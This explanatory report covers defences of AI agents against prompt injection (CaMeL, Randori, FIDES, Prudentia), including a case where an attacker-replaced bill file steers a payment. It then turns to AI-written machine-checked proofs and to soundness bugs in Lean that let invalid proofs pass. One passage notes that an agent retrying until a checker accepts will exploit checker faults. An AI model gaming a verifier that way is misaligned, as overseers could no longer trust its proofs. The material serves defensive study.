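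A guarantee based on labels also requires that the labels follow the data everywhere. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports gaps in CaMeL's tracking. For example, suppose a plan changes a variable only if a secret condition holds. CaMeL marks the variable as secret if the change happens. If it does not happen, the variable keeps its old value without a secret label, and that value reveals that the condition was false. The CaMeL paper did not prove that the tracking is sound, and named formalization as important future work.

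Garby and colleagues built a small programming language, LLMbda, in which every value has a label and every operation passes labels on. They proved that secret inputs cannot influence what an outsider observes, except through whether the program finishes. A similar result protects trusted values from untrusted inputs. The proof covers agents that write and run their own code, but it assumes that the developer has labelled the sources correctly and placed checks at the sensitive tools.

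### What the separation costs

An early summary in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) credits CaMeL with stopping nearly all attacks in AgentDojo at comparable task performance. Garby and colleagues got less favourable results when they reran it on the 16 banking tasks, three times each. They compared it with Randori, their own agent written in LLMbda. The table gives the share of tasks completed without an attack:

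| System | GPT-5.2 | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL without policy checks | 66.7% | 70.8% |
| CaMeL with policy checks | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Randori | 75.0% | 64.6% |
| Randori without endorsement | – | 54.2% |

With only 16 different tasks, the margins of error are about 20 percentage points or more, so the differences between Randori and CaMeL without checks are too small to be conclusive. The drop is larger when CaMeL's checks are on. These checks blocked every attack in the completed runs but also made many ordinary tasks impossible.

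Randori performs better with its checks on, partly because its plans can endorse untrusted data, that is, mark it as acceptable for a particular use. The model writes the endorsement into the plan before the agent reads any untrusted text, so the text cannot cause the endorsement. Across three models, Randori resisted attacks in all but two of 1,296 runs.

Both failures occurred in the same task, in which the user asks the agent to pay a bill described in a file that the attacker has replaced. The file determined the payment, as the user intended. Without endorsement, Randori blocks the attack but can no longer pay genuine bills from files. Labels cannot distinguish a false bill from a genuine one because they record where the text came from, which is the same in both cases.

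Garby and colleagues also examined how much each part of the design contributes. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needs a tool call or file access that would never appear in a plan for the task. Separating control from data is generally enough to stop these attacks. Stopping the other 47 depends on labels and policies, which account for the ordinary tasks that the system can no longer complete.

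FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, is more flexible. It hides untrusted results in variables, but the planning model may open a variable if it needs the content. FIDES then treats the model's context as untrusted and blocks consequential actions that require a trusted context. With its policies on, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. With GPT-4o, it completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic agent under the same kind of enforcement, and with the reasoning model o1, it completed 16% more.

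Kolluri and colleagues report that designs of this kind reduce task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%, but they consider the usual comparison unfair because the protected agent has to finish without human help, while the unprotected one may take any action as if a person had approved it. In practice, many companies would have someone approve the unprotected agent's risky actions, so Kolluri and colleagues count the approvals each agent needs. Their agent, Prudentia, extends FIDES by informing the planning model of the labels and policies, so that it can avoid plans the system would block. Prudentia completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES without any approval and reduced total approvals by a factor of up to 1.9.

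All these designs assume the user is trustworthy. That assumption suits a personal assistant, whose user owns the data and money involved. But a shop's customer-service agent takes requests from strangers, some of whom want money they are not owed. If the privileged model wrote its plan from the customer's message, a hostile customer could choose the plan.

The shop can adapt the design by treating the customer's message as untrusted data too. Its staff would write a fixed plan for each type of request, and the quarantined model would only sort the message into a type and extract the order number. A hostile customer could select the refund plan, but any customer may ask for a refund. The shop's records and the gate would determine what happens next. However, the agent can handle only requests the staff foresaw and has to pass the rest to a person.

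### The refund gate against a hostile user

A hostile user can say anything to the model, plant text in every field that customers may edit, withhold replies and use stolen credentials. These rules survive:

| Rule | What it still assumes |
|---|---|
| No payment before verification | Only the gate can pay, and only the identity service can send ver |
| No payment without an open request | The gate's record is true |
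| Payment only for orders that belong to the verified account | The order database is accurate, and customers cannot change an order's owner |
| Payment only to the original payment method or a gift card | Customers cannot change the stored payment method |
| A manager approves each payment that takes an order's total above $100 | The gate checks one payment at a time, and the manager decides correctly |
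| Every request ends in a payment or a refusal | The gate and its clock keep running, and the gate may refuse after a deadline |

None of them assumes anything about the language model or about the customer's honesty. The following rules do not survive, but the shop can guarantee something weaker in their place:

| Rule | How the user breaks it | What the shop can guarantee instead |
|---|---|---|
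| Every request eventually leads to a payment | Never completes verification | Every request ends in a payment or a refusal |
| No refund goes to an impostor | Uses stolen credentials | The money goes back to the card that paid |
| No refund rests on a false complaint | Lies about the goods | No payment before the warehouse records a return |

Guaranteeing that refunds go to the original card makes a stolen password much less useful, because any refund an impostor obtains goes to the genuine customer. The shop's current policy is weaker because it also allows refunds to gift cards, which someone who controls the account may be able to spend. Ending gift card refunds would close this gap, but customers whose original card no longer works would then have to ask a clerk for their refund.

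## How far machine-checked proof reaches

The rules that hold for the gate's design even against a hostile user may fail for the program the shop runs. Suppose the program stores the verified bit in a byte of memory next to the space for the customer's name. If it copies names without checking their length, a customer can enter a name long enough to overwrite that byte, and the gate will then pay without receiving ver. The design has no such trace because it has no memory to overwrite, so ruling out the attack requires a theorem about the code.

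### What a proof of code states

Such a theorem has the form

traces(P, M, E) ⊆ φ

P is the program. M is a model of what each machine instruction does to registers and memory. E is a model of everything outside the program, such as the operating system and the network. φ is the specification, the set of allowed traces. The theorem is that every trace P can produce when run on M with inputs from E is in φ.

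Engineers often prove this in two steps, with a design D in between:

traces(P, M, E) ⊆ traces(D) and traces(D) ⊆ φ

For the refund gate, synthesis supplies the second step. The first step, refinement, needs a relation between the program's states and the design's states, such as "the byte is 1 exactly when the design's bit is set, and 0 otherwise". The proof must show that each instruction either matches a step of the design or leaves the design's state unchanged. Without a length check, the proof fails at the instruction that copies the name, because an overlong name changes the byte while the design's bit stays the same. For the progress rule, the proof must also show that the program cannot run forever between two steps of the design.

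In a machine-checked proof, all of this is text in a formal language such as Lean or Rocq. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the definitions and axioms. It does not matter who wrote the proof, just as it did not matter how a language model found a circuit that passed the model checker. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, whose proof is hundreds of pages long. Once the kernel has checked the proof, a reader only has to confirm that the short formal statement expresses the theorem. A theorem about code takes more reading, because its statement includes M and E as well as φ.

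Whatever the kernel does not check belongs to the trusted base:

| Part of the trusted base | What the proof takes for granted | How the refund gate could still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | φ allows only what the shop wants | Two $90 refunds pass a rule about single payments |
| Compiler | The compiled program behaves like the source code | The compiler removes the length check |
| Hardware | The chip behaves like M | A memory fault flips the byte |
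| Proof checker | It accepts only valid proofs | It accepts a proof of a false theorem |
| Model of the operating system | Other programs cannot write to the gate's memory | A faulty driver does |
| Model of the network | Messages arrive as E describes | The network delivers an old ver a second time |

Some of these parts can be removed, though never the specification. For example, if P is the compiled program instead of the source code, the proof no longer depends on the compiler.

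Flaws in such parts still turn up. Anthropic's researchers used language models to search for logic bugs, which are violations of a rule the software should follow. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026), the researchers found new ones in the Rust compiler and in Caliptra, a component that is supposed to ensure that a chip runs only verified firmware. The Caliptra flaw could have let unverified firmware run during an update. A proof about Rust source code, or about a program on a chip that relies on Caliptra, would not have revealed either problem.

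### The fall in cost

The best-known proof of a large program is that of seL4, a small operating-system kernel. The original proof, from 2009, shows that the kernel's C code refines an abstract description of what the kernel should do. It assumed that the compiler, the hardware and a small amount of assembly code were correct, and later work extended the proof to the compiled program. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the effort at 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C. That is about 435 lines of code per person-year, which few companies could afford.

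Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected language models to change this because they can help write proofs even if they sometimes make things up. The checker rejects an invalid proof, and the model tries again.

In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026), agents proved every theorem in a benchmark about Rust programs, at a median of three minutes and about a dollar each. The benchmark's creators had found that writing proofs was the bottleneck for frontier models. The verifier's developers do not yet know how well agents will do on their customers' code, for which someone has to write the specifications from scratch.

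*An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (Sun, Fong and colleagues, 2026) tests a harder case, in which the system, CryptoProver, receives only the contracts of a library's public functions. It has to work out what each internal function must guarantee and then prove it, without changing the code. CryptoProver produced a new proof of Curve25519-dalek, a widely used cryptographic library whose developers' own proof took three people five months. It also verified a previously unverified implementation of the ChaCha20 cipher. In the terms of the section on contracts, CryptoProver finds the intermediate statement h that links two components, but people still supply the top-level contracts.

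A proof also needs upkeep. *Please measure verification burden* distinguishes one-time work from recurring work. Ochem (2026), who works for a company that sells verification tools, describes an example of recurring work in *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*. Ochem had proved some memory operations correct seven years earlier. The code had not changed, but the current version of the prover could no longer complete the proof because it searches differently. Ochem estimated that the repair would take several days, put it off for years, and finally gave it to an agent. A refund gate whose rules change every few months would need such repairs much more often.

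### No crashes in 239 test programs

In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem announced proofs about 123 open-source libraries, in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), Anthropic's model Claude wrote the proofs, which total 180 million lines.

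The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing. A fuzz test is a small program that passes an input to some of a library's functions, and the fuzzer runs it with huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. However long the fuzzer runs, it tries only a tiny share of the possible inputs, because the number of inputs of up to 64 MB has more than 150 million digits.

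EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes what Claude proved for each of the 239 entry points. On every input under 64 MB, the compiled test program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers write into the code). The proofs are about machine code for RISC-V, an open processor design, so they do not depend on the compiler. They cover single-threaded, statically linked programs in a modelled Linux environment, and the proof checker Rocq verified them, as РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* reports.

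For the functions that a test calls, the proofs rule out a large and dangerous class of attacks, including the overlong customer name. But the absence of crashes is a weak specification. A decompression library could satisfy it and still return the wrong data, unless the test contains an assertion about the output. The shop's refund gate, if verified this way, would never crash, but it might approve every refund request.

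The theorem also does not cover functions that no test calls, or programs that use the library from several threads at once. Most phones and servers do not have RISC-V processors, and the same source code compiled for their processors is a different program P. The proof does not transfer to that program without a further argument about the two compilers.

Attempting the proofs also exposed bugs that years of testing had missed. One, in an image decoder, appears only with an input of about 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory. In another, a counter could fall below zero during decompression and cause the program to write outside its memory. Claude repaired bugs that it found and then proved the repaired code. In those cases the proof covers only the repaired version, and the old release still has the bug.

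### Signal's encryption

On 10 November 2026, Google DeepMind announced a proof about libsignal that has a much stronger specification. Libsignal is the library that implements the messaging app Signal's encryption protocol, which WhatsApp and Google Messages also use.

According to Libnanews' *Signal*, the program P is libsignal compiled for Linux on AArch64, Arm's 64-bit instruction set. The proofs cover two parts of the protocol. PQXDH lets two people agree on a secret key even if one of them is offline, and the Triple Ratchet keeps replacing the keys during the conversation. The proofs establish confidentiality, authentication and protection after certain compromises. For example, if an attacker copies a phone's keys once, earlier messages should stay secret, and later ones should become secret again after the keys have changed.

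DeepMind's AlphaProof Code framework divides the work between people and agents. According to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), researchers and several models translated Signal's security goals into formal specifications, and human experts reviewed each one. Agents then wrote the proofs in Lean. About 1.2 million lines concern the protocol's specification, and 5.3 million connect it to the binary, instruction by instruction (Tom's Hardware, *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*). The agents also marked 1% of the codebase for people to check. The project took four weeks.

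The trusted part, which contains the specifications and the model of the machine, is about 26,000 lines long. No proof can show that these lines are right. Human review was feasible only because they make up just 0.4% of the total, but the trusted part is still three times as long as seL4's C code.

The low-level cryptographic functions appear only as contracts, which the proof assumes they satisfy. Some of these assumptions may become theorems, since CryptoProver verifies such functions. Others are unproved mathematical conjectures, such as that no efficient algorithm solves a particular problem. The proof also does not cover the rest of the app, so the theorem about libsignal would remain true even if someone added code to Signal that copied each message before encryption.

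A proof may succeed only because the specification is too weak. The team checked for this by putting two previously fixed bugs back into a copy of the code. In both cases, the system proved that the faulty version is insecure. The specification is therefore strong enough to exclude those two bugs, but, like a hand-written test of a company policy, this check provides little evidence about bugs of other kinds.

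DeepMind's researchers wrote that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove", and that most of their effort went into specifications. According to Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto*, one of them, Swarat Chaudhuri, does not want AI to write both the goals and the proofs, because it would then set the standard for judging its own work. A similar project elsewhere may need more than the four weeks this one took. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* notes that earlier verification work by the Signal Foundation sped up the analysis, and that Google has not disclosed the cost.

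Even a well-studied protocol can have design flaws. In *Automated formal analysis of Signal's Double Ratchet*, Cheval, Jacomme and Richards (2026) gave the first formal analysis to cover all the features of an earlier key-renewal mechanism, including messages that arrive out of order. They report attacks, fixes and proofs. An analysis that left out late messages could not have found an attack that depends on them, however carefully its proofs were checked.

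| | seL4 | Anthropic and Theorem | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 8,700 lines of C | 239 test programs, compiled for RISC-V | libsignal, compiled for AArch64 |
| Property | The kernel behaves as its abstract description allows | The program exits normally on inputs under 64 MB | Confidentiality, authentication and protection after certain compromises |
| Lines of proof | 200,000 | 180 million | About 6.5 million |
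| Outside the original proof | Compiler, assembly code, hardware | Other processors, several threads, wrong results | The app, low-level cryptography, hardware |

### Where faults in verified systems lay

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) reports 16 bugs found by reviewing and testing three systems whose developers had proved them correct. Eleven were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects each system to the operating system and the network, three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools. None was in the verified protocols. Some of the bugs had serious effects, such as crashing servers or giving clients wrong answers.

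Most of the eleven bugs in the connecting layer were failures of E. In one system, for example, the layer assumed that the network never delivers a message twice, but the network protocol it used doesn't guarantee this. The refund gate has a similar layer, in which an unverified function converts the identity service's reply to the signal ver. If that function treats a garbled reply as a success, the gate's proof is useless. A shop with a limited testing budget should spend much of it on this layer.

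Newer cases follow a similar pattern. In 2026, ten agents built and proved lean-zip, an implementation of the compression format zlib, without human help. *Who watches the watchers* describes tests of this library that found two bugs. One let an attacker make the program unavailable, which no specification had ruled out. The other was a memory error in Lean's own runtime, the software that executes Lean programs, which the proofs assumed to be correct. The tests found no error in the code that the proofs covered.

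A proof can also be about a model that the code no longer matches. Category Labs verifies parts of the Monad blockchain, and its *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* discusses a feature that limits how far an account can spend down its balance. Formal verification caught problems in the feature's design, but it can miss a problem that arises when the implementation departs from the proved model. Proofs about compiled code, such as those for Signal, close this particular gap.

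During the summer of 2026, people using language models found several ways to get Lean to accept invalid proofs. Faults in proof checkers had been rare enough that most people ignored them, and Kleppmann had written that a small, verified checker makes it virtually impossible to get an invalid proof accepted.

The first flaw became public on 22 July. A Lean file can run programs while Lean reads it, and a malicious program could make the kernel accept any theorem. According to the release notes of Lean (2026), such programs could already bypass the check in more direct ways, and comparator, the recommended tool for checking proofs from untrusted sources, was not affected.

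The second fault was worse. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers. The disproof exploited an error in how the kernel handles certain nested definitions, and it worked even with comparator. According to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the developers published a fix one hour after they received a short version of the exploit on 28 July.

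In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* reported a third fault, this time outside the kernel, in a function that cuts strings. The fault led Lean 4.33.1 to mark a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as correct. Other tools have had such faults too. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes an error in an SMT solver that could have invalidated proofs about cryptographic programs.

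The usual protection is a second checker. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of Lean's kernel in several languages, and that two versions are unlikely to share a bug. This argument is good for honest proofs, where an error would have to hit a fault in both checkers by accident, but weaker against someone who looks for faults on purpose. The independent checker nanoda lacked the error that Kumar exploited but had a different one, and Lean's release notes describe how Kumar showed that one proof can exploit both.

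Language models fall somewhere between these two cases. A model usually isn't trying to deceive anyone, but an agent that keeps trying until the checker accepts its proof will also use a fault in the checker if that gets the proof accepted. Teams that use millions of lines of machine-written proof should therefore treat them like proofs from an untrusted supplier, by checking them with several up-to-date checkers and running none of their code in the same process as the kernel.

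Stating the rule correctly matters at least as much. Anthropic tested its bug search on 21 known logic bugs. When the model had to infer the violated rule from the code, the best method found 11. The same method found 20 when the researchers supplied the rule, and another, in which the model writes an informal argument that the code obeys the rule, found all 21.

### Including the world in the proof

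For the programs above, E describes an operating system or a network, and φ concerns what a program computes. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues (2024), proposes to go much further and prove that an AI system will not cause harm in the world. The proposal has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world.
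- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The guarantee may be probabilistic. The world model can also leave some probabilities open, because nobody knows them. One way to write such a guarantee is

P_w(harm) ≤ ε for every w in W

where W is a set of possible worlds, each with its own probabilities. The verifier has to establish the bound for all of them.

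For the shop, the specification could be "no customer loses money through a false refund". The world model would then have to include customers, thieves, the post and the ways people lose their passwords. The gate's proof needed none of this because its rules mention only signals.

Andrew Dickson objects to this step in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). Proofs about programs can be strong because proofs are about symbols and programs are made of them. Physical systems are harder to prove things about because we lack models of biology or human behaviour precise enough to support a proof, and we cannot measure the starting conditions well enough to apply such models if we had them. For example, guaranteeing that a DNA synthesis machine never makes anything dangerous would require predicting what an arbitrary sequence does in a human body. Dickson expects at most guarantees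 about rough approximations of the world over short periods.

Sanjit Seshia, Dorsa Sadigh and Shankar Sastry had described the same difficulty in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016), where environment modelling is the first of five challenges. For a self-driving car in traffic, the designer may not even know which variables the model needs, let alone how the people around the car behave. Seshia is also a co-author of the 2024 proposal, so one can recognise the problem without accepting Dickson's conclusion. There are three main replies.

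First, the world model can be conservative, as a shield's model must be, allowing behavior that may never occur. But a very permissive model can make the specification impossible to meet. For example, if the shop's model allows any thief to know any password, no gate can both pay refunds and keep them from impostors. Conservative models therefore work best for specifications that need few assumptions about the world, such as "refunds go back to the original card".

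The second reply is that a bound on the probability of harm is enough, and that engineers already accept such bounds for aircraft and bridges. But the bound ε holds only if the world model is adequate. If there is a probability δ that it is not, then

P(harm) ≤ ε + δ

If ε is one in a billion and δ is one in a hundred, the total is still about one in a hundred. More proof work lowers only ε. Lowering δ requires evidence about the world, which is hard to get for rare events or intelligent opponents. A monitor helps only if it can detect in time that the world has departed from the model, and if a safe fallback exists, which is often not the case for actions such as bank payments that usually cannot be reversed once sent.

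The third and most convincing reply is to choose domains in which the relevant part of the world is narrow or artificial, as the proofs of 2026 do. Processor instructions have published definitions, and the Signal proof replaces the vague idea of a capable attacker with stated limits on what attackers can compute. But these successes do not answer Dickson's objection, because none of the projects had to model a person or a physical process. They show that the verifier in the 2024 proposal is becoming easy to provide, while building the world model remains about as hard as it was.

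The largest attempt to build all three parts is the Safeguarded AI programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder. It began in 2024 with £59 million and Dalrymple as director. The original plan was to develop mathematical languages for world models and specifications, train specialised AI systems to work with them, and try the results in restricted domains such as electricity grids. In late 2025, ARIA dropped the plan to train specialised systems because general-purpose models were improving so quickly that it no longer saw a need to build its own. It moved its effort to the tools people use to write, combine and check world models and specifications.
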